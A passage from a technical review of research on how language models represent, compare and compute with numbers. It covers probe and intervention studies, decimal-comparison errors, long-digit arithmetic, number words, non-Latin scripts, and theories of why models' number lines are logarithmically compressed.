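This showed that a few attention heads in the middle layers copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLPs use it to raise the probability of later years. When only these parts received the true start year and the rest of the model received 1701, the score was still 72.7%. When these parts received 1701 and the rest received the true start year, it fell to −36.6%. Within one MLP, no single neuron could do the comparison, because each neuron always favours the same years and only the strength varies. The ten most important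 neurons together produced a rough version of the comparison, much like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues later described for arithmetic.

The hidden states entering these MLPs arranged the start years in order, but the comparison didn't seem to depend much on this order, since removing the directions that showed it changed the score very little. Removing everything a linear probe could read about the start year from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that the MLPs work as a lookup table, with a memorised list of later years for each start year.

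The same components handled some other sentences well, including one about a range of prices, but they also became active where they should not have. Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 again favoured years after 1732. It completed "1732 is smaller than 17" with 32. So GPT-2 had a mechanism for producing later years in familiar kinds of sentence, but not a general ability to compare numbers.

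### Facts that the prompt does not state

Models can also answer questions about numbers they have to recall, such as a birth year. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 questions like "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the hidden states at the name. They used partial least squares to find directions that varied with the model's answers. In the 13-billion-parameter version, seven such directions predicted the stated birth years with an R² of 0.91.

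The researchers then pushed the hidden states along one direction at a time, in steps from −1 to 1, where 1 is roughly the largest value found in the data. The table shows the model's answers for two examples, Popper (born in 1902) and Zittau (a town in Germany).

| Push | Popper's birth year | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.3 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
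| 0.3 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The answers rise with the push, but not smoothly. The population answers jump to figures that are common in text, those for China and the whole world. Across 100 people or places for each property, the average rank correlation between the push and the answer was 0.84 for birth years and 0.65 for populations.

Pushing along a birth-year direction also changed answers about other properties. Some of this is expected, since a person born later usually dies later. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, however, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. The smaller model may partly use a general direction for "more", which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question.

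Heinzerling and Inui ended by asking whether a model would use such directions to say which of two people was born first. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested this on Llama 3 8B with questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They used only people and places whose birth year, death year or latitude the model had given correctly. A model that recalled both facts and compared them should have answered almost every question correctly. With the best of ten prompts, Llama was right about 75% of the time for birth and death years and 56% for latitudes. With several other prompts, its accuracy was close to chance.

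Partial least squares again recovered the underlying values well, with R² above 0.8. Shifting the second name's hidden state along the leading direction changed the yes-or-no answer more often than a random shift did. The difference was clear for years but small for latitude. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years.

This suggests that the models use the direction when they compare, but the test counted any changed answer as a success. If the push makes the model treat Messi's birth year as later, it should change some "no" answers to "yes" and no "yes" answers to "no". A push that merely disrupted the model would cause both kinds of change, so counting them separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

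### 5.7 × 10² against 580

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* compares what a probe can read with what the same model answers. It uses pairs in which one number is in scientific notation and the other is not, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The researchers chose such pairs because the models had no trouble when both numbers used the same notation. (Mistral's failure on pairs like 47 and 83 in Cacioli's tests suggests that this depends on the prompt.)

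In Mistral's best layer, the linear probe for a number's logarithm had a median error of about 2.3% on these artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The 2.3% figure depends on training the probe on both notations. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² of 0.56), and one trained only on scientific notation did even worse on decimals (0.34).

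An error of 2.3% is too large for close comparisons. For example, 580 is only 1.75% larger than 5.7 × 10², which is 570. If the errors for the two numbers were independent and followed a bell curve, the decoded value for 580 would be the larger one only about 64% of the time, or 52% with the error found on scientific papers. In the experiment, comparing decoded values was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other, which is worse than independent errors of 2.3% would produce. A consistent bias between the notations could explain this, because every pair contains one number in each notation.

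A second kind of probe did much better. The researchers trained it to predict which number was larger directly from the last token of the question. They then showed the models one solved example and asked them for the answer. The table gives the accuracy on 1,600 new pairs and two results after further training.

| Model | Ranking probe (%) | Model's answer (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning with the probe's loss (%) |
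|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

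GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, and its smaller version answered 92.1% correctly. Outsiders can't probe either model, so the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is known only for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Some of the wrong answers have little to do with the size of the numbers. Llama 2 chose whichever position had held the correct answer in the solved example, and switched positions when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. Mistral behaved similarly, though less consistently. Their scores of about 50% therefore reflect copying the example's pattern rather than failed attempts to compare the numbers. Showing up to five examples, with the correct answer alternating between positions, helped every model. The small models still did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, while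 the two GPT-4.1 models got 75% to 85% of these right.

### Does the model compare, or does the probe?

The title of the paper implies that the models compute the comparison but don't output the result. The ranking probe could instead be making the comparison, since a linear probe can subtract one stored number from another. For example, if the hidden state held the base-2 logarithms of 570 and 580 (9.155 and 9.180), weights of 1 and −1 would give −0.025, and the minus sign would show that 580 is larger.

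The close pairs are the best evidence that the ranking probe did more than subtract two noisy magnitudes. Subtraction should fail when the numbers are close, as comparing the decoded values did, but in four of the seven models the ranking probe did much better. It also did better than another probe trained to predict the ratio of the two numbers from the same token. The researchers conclude that these four models presumably carry out the comparison internally. That is plausible, but a ranking probe could also pick up differences between individual digits, which a probe for overall size has less reason to use.

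The first two columns of the table also differ in how much training data was used, since the probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs and the model saw only one example. After the models were fine-tuned on the same 8,000 pairs, the average gap between the probe and the answer shrank from 39 percentage points to about 5, and Llama 3.1 outperformed its probe. This shows that the models could easily learn to answer from the information they had, but not whether they were already making the comparison before fine-tuning, which could have taught them to make it.

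In the last column, the researchers trained each model and a ranking probe together:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.02 × probe loss

Adding a probe's loss to fine-tuning trains the model to make the ranking easy to read from a late layer as well as to give the right answer. This raised average accuracy by 3.22 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Almost half of that gain comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which improved by 11 points, while Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The researchers take the gain as a sign that better internal representations lead to better answers. But the probe's loss is also a second training signal for the same task, so it could help even if the original representations were good enough.

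A direct test would be to change the hidden state along the ranking probe's direction and check whether the model switches its answer to the other number. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try this. In the nearest equivalent, Cacioli shifted Llama's hidden state along its magnitude direction, which had only a slight effect on its answers.

### Quantities with units

Units add another step, because the larger numeral can belong to the smaller quantity. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Most of the models were Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but the study also included a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

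The right answer depends on a sum of two differences, where r is the number and s is the size of its unit in metres:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithm of 110 is 1.96 higher than that of 1.2, but the logarithm of a metre is 2 higher than that of a centimetre. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. Accuracy depended heavily on the size of this margin. In one test, accuracy was 75% to 79% when the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6, and 100% when one was 10 to 100 times the other. The drop for close pairs resembles the ratio effect in people, which Cacioli also found in Llama.

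A model could convert both quantities to the same unit and compare 1.1 m with 1.2 m, or it could weigh two rough cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. To choose between these explanations, Sasaki's team measured how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other and tried to predict this preference from several descriptions of the pair. The table shows the R² of these predictions for metric lengths in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. "Close pairs" are those within a factor of 1.6.

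| Description | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| The logarithm of each quantity on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| The exact differences in number and unit | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The two rough cues predict the preference best, by a wide margin for close pairs. Sasaki and colleagues got the same ranking for close pairs when they replaced the linear predictors with small neural networks. They conclude that the models rely on separate heuristics for numbers and units.

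Pairs with matching units could account for part of this result. When both lengths are in centimetres, comparing the numerals is enough to give the correct answer. If a model strongly prefers the right answer when the units match but gives both answers similar probabilities when they differ, the two cues would fit its preferences well, because together they show whether the units match, which the common-scale values do not. Such a model might still convert units, but imprecisely. Reporting the results separately for matching and differing units would settle whether the matching pairs contribute to the result.

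The team also used distributed alignment search to intervene on the hidden states. In each test, they took the number difference from one question and the unit difference from another, and inserted both into a third. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the answer matched the prediction about 89% of the time, averaged over three layers. Swapping the two common-scale values worked about 81% of the time. Chance was 50%, and untrained directions did no better.

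This is good evidence that the model compares numbers and units separately, but weaker evidence that it uses heuristics, because the predicted answer came from adding the two differences exactly, and that sum always gives the correct comparison. The high success rate for common-scale values suggests that the model also holds some information about those values. The researchers say that they cannot rule out exact computation.

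Models that write out their reasoning can convert units as part of it. Asked to compare 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, a reasoning version of Qwen3 converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose the second. For easy pairs, it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was far larger.

### 9.11 and 9.8

In July 2024, many people noticed that well-known chatbots said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao among the models that got the question wrong. ChatGPT and Kimi changed to the correct answer when users added "in terms of numerical value". This suggests that they could compare decimals but had interpreted the question differently, perhaps as one about software versions or dates, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

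Tokenization is a common explanation for this error, but it doesn't account for every case. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, points out that many tokenizers split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", so a model may compare 11 with 9. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B reasoned that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. But Qwen models use a separate token for each digit, so Qwen2.5 received "11" as two tokens. It may have learned to compare the digits this way from text in which people compare version numbers or make the same mistake. Even a small model can get such comparisons right. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly compares 8.11 with 8.9 by rewriting 8.9 as 8.90.

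Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the cause of its error in comparing 9.8 and 9.11. Asked which is bigger, the model chose 9.11 every time in a question-and-answer layout and 95% of the time in its standard chat layout. With a plain prompt ending in "Answer:", it was always right. Each rate comes from 1,000 runs with randomness turned off, so repeating the runs adds little information.

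Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a successful run into a failing one, which corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction caused the error. Replacing whole hidden states produced gibberish, so the repair worked only for this part of the model. According to the paper, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough, and odd-numbered heads never worked. Nothing in the model's design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones, so this result needs replication. The paper is also inconsistent about the prompts. The question-and-answer layout works according to the appendix but fails according to the main text.

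The error is also narrower than the usual explanations predict. Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals:

| Pair | Plain prompt | Question-and-answer layout | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Failed |

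A model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would get all five wrong, since 12 is more than 7 and 25 is more than 4. Llama got three of them right in both layouts. Its trouble with 9.11 therefore seems to depend on both the layout of the prompt and those particular numbers, perhaps because "9.11" is so common as a date.

Leading models from 2026 compared decimals correctly in two polls by the AI company Opper. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and a fourth model all answered no to *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?* GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 were also right in a Japanese version, *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?* ("Is it correct that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11?"). Gemini added that 9.11 would be the later software version. Each model gave a single answer to a question widely discussed online, so these results are weak evidence of how well models compare decimals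 in general.

Ni still lists the 9.11 comparison as a frequent error of state-of-the-art models, but these answers don't support that claim. Ni's own tests are more informative because they vary the length of the numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate on much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3, while GPT-5.4 was strong at comparing whole numbers. Ni attributes such differences to the models' tokenizers, but the models also differ in their training data and methods, and the tests don't separate these causes.

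## Loss of precision for large, rare and written-out numbers

Most precise results about number vectors concern whole numbers below 1,000 written in ordinary digits. Models make more mistakes with longer numerals, number words and unfamiliar scripts. This may be because the hidden state is imprecise, because the number is split awkwardly into tokens, or because the model fails to use information the hidden state contains. Only some experiments can distinguish these causes.

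### Numbers that span several tokens

Llama 3 splits 4718293 into 471, 829 and 3. The value of the whole number is

4718293 = 471 × 10,000 + 829 × 10 + 3

Each token's multiplier depends on how many digits follow it, so the model can't compute the multiplier for 471 when it processes that token. Attention heads have to move information from the earlier tokens to the last one, which takes a few layers.

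Štefánik and colleagues tested how many of a long number's tokens their wave-based probe could recover from the last token's hidden state. They took BBC news text too recent to be in the models' training data and replaced its numbers with ones between 10³ and 10¹⁸, which span two to six tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the probe identified the token just before the last one 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for a token five positions before the last.

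TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that predicts a model's output tokens from a hidden state, did much worse than the probe. It recovered number pieces only about half the time, and none from more than two tokens back, although it could recover some ordinary words from five tokens back. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that TunedLens is unsuited to numbers. Training may explain some of the gap, because their probe learned to find numbers while TunedLens learned to imitate the model's output.

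Although the score for distant pieces is near zero, the first piece of an 18-digit number is still in the hidden state at its own token, where attention heads in later layers can look it up. When Zhu and colleagues intervened on the hidden states in four-digit sums, the state at each digit affected only that digit's contribution to the answer. They could also estimate the size of ten-digit numbers by probing the hidden state at the last digit, so a rough magnitude may reach the end of a number even when the exact leading digits do not.

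### Sums of long integers

This affects models' answers to long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of random numbers and give only the answer. They set 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Even that version sometimes failed to use the code or miscopied its result.

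Two kinds of mistake made up about 92% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% by GPT-5. The first is misalignment, where the model shifts one number sideways before adding. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one digit gives 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115 instead of 679011. The second is a mistaken carry in a borderline case, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. In 462 + 337 = 799, the last two digits of each number add up to 99, so there is no carry into the hundreds. A model that estimates this sum as about 100 might start its answer with 8.

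Misalignment is closely related to tokenization. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize each digit separately, most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left over at the end. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping digits affects the form of the error but isn't the root cause.

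Borderline carries mostly looked like independent accidents. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. If p, the chance of an error on each one, is 2%, the model would get them all right 74% of the time. Bie and colleagues compared this formula with the number of borderline carries each model handled before its first mistake, and it often fitted well, especially for Gemma 3 27B. For this kind of error, longer numbers seem to be harder mainly because they offer more chances for a mistake, not because each digit becomes less precise.

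Researchers can find carries inside a model, but they have not shown how the model uses them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read the carries at every layer of Olmo 3 7B as it added numbers of up to six digits. Dalton then tried to reverse a carry by swapping part of the hidden state between matched problems. On 64 test pairs, this produced exactly the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the finished model and 1.6% of the time in a version from an earlier stage of training. Replacing whole hidden states never produced the predicted answer. The model may spread the carry over many places, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

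Writing out intermediate steps helps models with long numbers. In Ni's tests of basic number tasks, Gemini 3's accuracy on longer numbers rose from 63.4% with minimal reasoning to 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens. On shorter numbers, extended reasoning lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%. Ni argues that reasoning helps with procedures such as carrying but can't change how the model represents its input. A model can partly overcome this limit by rewriting a long number with spaces between its digits, which gives it different tokens to work with.

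The newest models make errors only on much longer sums. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten models on 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, where they got 37, 36 and 27 out of 40 right. Bie's team had asked for the answer alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from being allowed to write out their working.

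Small models can also add long numbers if a separate program lines up the digits. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved at most 23 of Mohsenvand's 220 problems unaided. Mohsenvand then trained it to handle one small step at a time, such as adding two digits and a carry, while an ordinary program laid out the columns and moved along them. With this setup, the model solved all 220. Addition has only 242 possible columns, counting blanks, so Mohsenvand could check every one.

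In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent instead wrote an addition circuit directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models. The circuit measures the length of the two numbers and uses it to fetch the matching digits. In all ten sessions, the altered models made no errors on test sums of up to 30 digits, although the agent could run them only on sums of up to 12 digits. The models have a known weakness on sums with five to eight consecutive columns that each add up to 9, which seldom occur at random. Both projects suggest that small models represent single digits well enough but have difficulty lining them up and carrying.

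### Numbers that are rare in the training text

In older models, accuracy also depended on how common a number was. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J, whose training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then asked the model to add and multiply pairs of numbers, one below 100 and the other from 1 to 50. The table shows how much more accurate the model was on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth when the prompt contained two solved examples.

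| Task | Overall accuracy (%) | Gap by frequency of the first number (points) | Gap by how often the first number and the answer appear together (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |

A gap of 77.6 points means the model got at most 22.4% of the products right for the least frequent numbers, even though these still appear millions of times in the Pile. On one easy task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, the gap fell from 38.8 points with two solved examples to zero with eight, and accuracy with eight was 99.6%.

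Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the difference. It could instead arise because small and round numbers, which are more common, are also easier to multiply. Their comparison of 23 and 24 is stronger evidence for an effect of frequency, because the numbers are almost equal but accuracy differed by more than 20 points. That gap could still have other causes, since 24 has many small factors and appears in every conversion from days to hours. The experiment also measured only answers, so it can't show whether GPT-J represented rare numbers less precisely or had just seen fewer products involving them.

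Levy and Geva reply that frequency may explain the errors of older models better than those of newer ones. Llama 3 8B can add seven two-digit numbers with about 50% accuracy, and it can't have memorised the answers, because there are roughly 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than any training text could contain. Frequency could still have a weaker effect, however. Every two-digit number is common, and a model that calculates the answers might still do so more reliably with the most familiar numbers.

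Rarity probably matters less for the embeddings of newer models, because their tokenizers build every long number from the same short pieces. Even a 15-digit number that never appeared in the training text consists of familiar tokens. The few numbers that Kadlčík and colleagues' probe misread in Llama 3 1B included 0 and 4, which are common.

### Numbers written in words

Number words mark place value more clearly than digit tokens do, since "forty" always means four tens while the token "471" can stand for different amounts. But a model still has to connect the words to the same values as the digits. Levy and Geva tested this in Llama 3 8B by applying their circular probes, trained only on digits, to the words "zero" to "fifty". The probes did best at layer 14, where they got 35 of the 51 words right (68.6%).

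The probes could not have done this well unless words and digits shared some of their structure. The other 16 errors are harder to interpret because digits and words occupy separate regions of the vector space, and a probe fitted to one region may misread values in the other even if the model represents them precisely. A probe trained on number words would help show whether the precision is really lower.

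Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on the words "one" to "ten", each time leaving out one word for testing. Depending on the model, the probes identified five to eight of the ten missing words, compared with 11 of 12 months. Each probe had only nine words to learn from, so these failures are weak evidence that the vectors are imprecise. Deng and colleagues found that text embedding models were slightly more accurate with number words than with digits, but poor with both.

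Neural networks long had trouble turning digits into words and would sometimes produce a fluent name for the wrong number. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, tested models on this task with six invented languages, whose number names the models could not have seen before. In the one closest to English, 2022 is *kei kero keifti sei*. Another puts the units before the tens, as German does. Each model received a few dozen examples, such as the numbers from 1 to 30 and some round numbers, and then had to name 500 other numbers below a million.

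Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did very badly on three of the languages when it inferred the rules by reasoning, and got almost nothing right when it wrote a program to apply them. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four languages by either method. Its apparent errors in the other two came from a bug in the researchers' grammar, which applied a special rule for "one" to every multiplier beginning with the digit 1, such as 163. Li and Sproat consider the problem practically solved, though only with a model trained on far more text than any child encounters. Their test covers the rules for naming numbers and doesn't require the model to represent how large the numbers are.

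### Other scripts and formats

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote the same 336 arithmetic problems in ordinary digits and in the digits of 20 other scripts, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Average accuracy fell by 66% to 87%, depending on the model.

The models recognised most of the digits. When the task was just to rewrite a number in ordinary digits, Claude got 92% exactly right, GPT-4o and Gemini 89%, and Llama 77%. They mostly failed when they had to calculate and reply in the original script with only the answer, which left no room to translate the problem first.

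The researchers estimated the penalty for each script with a regression on the odds of a correct answer, the ratio of right to wrong answers. They left out Gemini and five scripts because accuracy was often close to zero. The last column of the table shows the accuracy to expect, given the penalty, from a model that gets 90% right with ordinary digits.

| Script | Share of digits in samples of training text (%) | Change in log-odds | Equivalent accuracy (%) |
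|---|---|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic | 12.2 | −1.29 | 71 |
| Devanagari | 9.1 | −2.00 | 55 |
| Bengali | 1.4 | −2.19 | 50 |
| Khmer | 0.7 | −2.01 | 55 |
| Kannada | 0.2 | −2.02 | 54 |
| Tamil | 0.1 | −3.41 | 23 |
| Chinese | 0.3 | −3.54 | 21 |

These figures hold the number of tokens per digit constant. Extra tokens lowered accuracy further, so the raw drops were larger. Rarity explains only some of the differences between scripts, since models did much better with Kannada than with Chinese, although both are rare. The Chinese problems use written-out numbers, such as "three hundred eighty-two ten-thousands, six thousand nine hundred ninety-five" for 3,826,995, so the model has to interpret place words and regroup the digits as well as recognise them.

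A list pairing each digit with its ordinary equivalent helped the models most. Writing the problem in a language that matched the script also helped, but telling the models which script they were reading didn't. Reddy and colleagues say that such prompts can greatly narrow the gap, but their regression suggests a smaller improvement. The list raised the log-odds by 0.58, enough to lift accuracy from 50% to 64%, while the penalties in the table range from 1.29 to 3.54. The regression assumes that the list helps equally with every script, so it may understate the benefit for some.

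Prompting worked much better for unfamiliar formats. The researchers rewrote the problems with other conventions, such as 922.436,38 for 922,436.38. Most models coped fairly well when they could answer in any format, but accuracy fell when the answer had to match the format of the question, so much of the difficulty was in writing the answer rather than understanding the numbers. Two solved examples raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.69. This more than offset the penalty for four of the five unfamiliar formats, and it offset three quarters of the penalty for the fifth, 922.436,38.

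Reddy and colleagues suspect that Gemini did especially poorly with formatted numbers partly because it splits numbers into single digits. But in their data, Qwen3 4B, which also splits numbers this way, was the best of the small models and, with the right prompt, about as accurate as the large ones.

### Compression, rarity and token boundaries

If compression of the number line caused these errors, precision would fall smoothly as numbers grew, however they were written. If rarity were the cause, rare numbers would produce more errors than common ones of the same size. If token boundaries were the cause, errors would depend on where the tokenizer splits the digits.

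Few of the failures in this section seem to come from a compressed number line. A problem in Devanagari contains the same quantities as one in ordinary digits, so compression wouldn't explain why models do worse on it. GPT-5's better results at every third length fit an effect of token boundaries, whereas compression gives no reason for a longer number to be easier. Compression is a more plausible explanation for errors in comparing numbers close in value, such as those in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, although those pairs also mixed two notations.

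A number's written form can also distort the number line. In his study of digit-count boundaries, Cacioli measured the distances between the vectors for numbers from 70 to 130 in six models. He compared these with two predictions, one using logarithmic distance alone and the other adding a fixed jump for pairs on opposite sides of 100. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, adding the jump raised the best correlation from 0.44 to 0.68. A similar jump at 150 made almost no difference. Llama reads all these numbers as single tokens, so a change in token count can't be the cause.

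The jump makes 99 and 100 easier to tell apart, so it is not a loss of precision, but it could look like a change in the line's spacing in a study that covers only a few numbers. Cacioli attributes the jump to the extra digit. The first digit also changes at 100, from 7, 8 or 9 to 1, but not at 150, so this change could also explain the jump. Repeating the test around 200, where the first digit changes but the length does not, would distinguish the two explanations.

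## Training experiments and theory on where the structure comes from

A model's number line and digit circles must come from the training text, the way the tokenizer divides it, and the training process, because no one designs them. The evidence is strongest for the digits, because researchers have retrained models on altered text and checked which changes make the digits unreadable in the model. Explanations of the compressed number line still depend mostly on mathematical arguments and correlations.

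### Why common numbers might get more room

Text contains far more small numbers than large ones, and this alone could favour a compressed line. Suppose a system stores each number as a position on a line of fixed length, and the positions are equally imprecise everywhere. A slip of one millimetre causes an error of 10 where ten numbers share a millimetre, but an error of only 1 where each number has a millimetre to itself. To keep its average error low, the system should give more room to the most frequent numbers, which in text are the small ones.

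Let p(n) be how often the system needs the number n, and r(n) the room it gives to n. The typical error at n is proportional to 1/r(n), so the average error is proportional to

Σ p(n) / r(n)

The total room is fixed. Giving n more room reduces the average error at a rate of p(n)/r(n)², where p(n) is the frequency of n and r(n) is its room. In the best arrangement this rate is the same for every number, since otherwise moving room from one number to another would lower the average error. The room for each number is therefore proportional to the square root of its frequency.

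If the frequency of a number n falls as 1/n², its space on the line falls as 1/n. The number 10 appears a hundredth as often as 1 and gets a tenth of the space. Its position is the sum of the spaces for the numbers up to it, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, and this sum grows roughly logarithmically as n increases. So a logarithmic line minimizes the average error for numbers with these frequencies.

The result depends on the system's objective. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) considers an idealized system that represents size as a single quantity and must distinguish numbers, with common numbers weighted more heavily. The best position for a number is then its cumulative frequency, the share of all mentions that go to numbers up to that size. Each number therefore gets space in proportion to its frequency, and the line is logarithmic if frequency falls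 as 1/n. The table shows how position grows with n under each rule.

| Frequency falls as | Room proportional to the square root of frequency | Room proportional to frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n^0.77 | n^0.61 | n^0.23 |
| 1/n | n^0.5 | log n |
| 1/n² | log n | More compressed than log n |

The exponent in the first row is Cacioli's measurement for integers up to 1,000 in web text. He regards any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 as close enough to produce a roughly logarithmic line. But at 0.77, the step from 100 to 1,000 would be 1.7 times the step from 10 to 100 under one rule and about four times under the other. In his models, the two steps were almost equal. If both measurements are right, the models compress numbers more than their frequency would explain, and something else probably contributes.

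### Which assumptions a language model meets

Small numbers are more common than large ones in a language model's training text, as in the idealized system, but the model differs in other ways. It represents a number as a vector with thousands of entries instead of a point on a single line. The vector has no random noise, since the same text always produces the same vector. Training also doesn't directly reward near misses. If the next token is "417", probability assigned to "418" helps no more than probability assigned to "900". Information about size still helps when the model can't predict the exact number, because it can spread its probability over numbers of a plausible size.

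The assumption of a single number line is the easiest to check. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that track the size of numbers in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and found them in every one. On numbers not used to select the neurons, the best neuron's activity correlated with its fitted response at 0.68 to 0.98. In a code based on cumulative frequency, such neurons should respond more strongly as numbers grow. Many did, but every model also had hundreds or thousands of neurons that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with size misses this second kind. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models only partly follow the theoretical optimum.

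In people and animals, the spread of repeated estimates grows in proportion to the number, so estimates of 40 vary about twice as much as estimates of 20. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, tested whether language models show the same pattern. He reused the hidden states from his study of Weber's law, in which each of 26 numbers appeared in five sentences, and measured how much each number's five vectors differed. Along the main direction that encodes size, the spread shrank as numbers grew, roughly as n^−0.19 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and n^−0.21 in Mistral 7B. The spread also correlated with the number's frequency in text (rank correlation about 0.84), which Cacioli attributes to common numbers appearing in more varied contexts.

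He concludes that models have the same geometry as biological number systems but the opposite noise. The contrast is much weaker, because he expected the spread along the models' line to grow in proportion to n. In biological systems, it is the error in the estimated number that grows in proportion to n, and a constant spread on a logarithmic line is enough to produce that. A spread that shrinks as n^−0.19 on such a line would still make errors in the decoded number grow as n^0.81, only slightly slower than n. The five vectors also differ because the sentences differ, so their spread is only a rough measure of noise.

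### Number frequencies in four corpora

In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, the researchers looked for the effect of frequency in existing models. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four training corpora and fitted the formula

count(N) ∝ N^α

A more negative α means large numbers are rarer. AlQuabeh's scaling factor β was estimated in nine base models trained on these corpora. Models trained on corpora with relatively more large numbers tended to have less compressed number lines. Models with less compressed lines also did better at comparing numbers, as judged by the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers.

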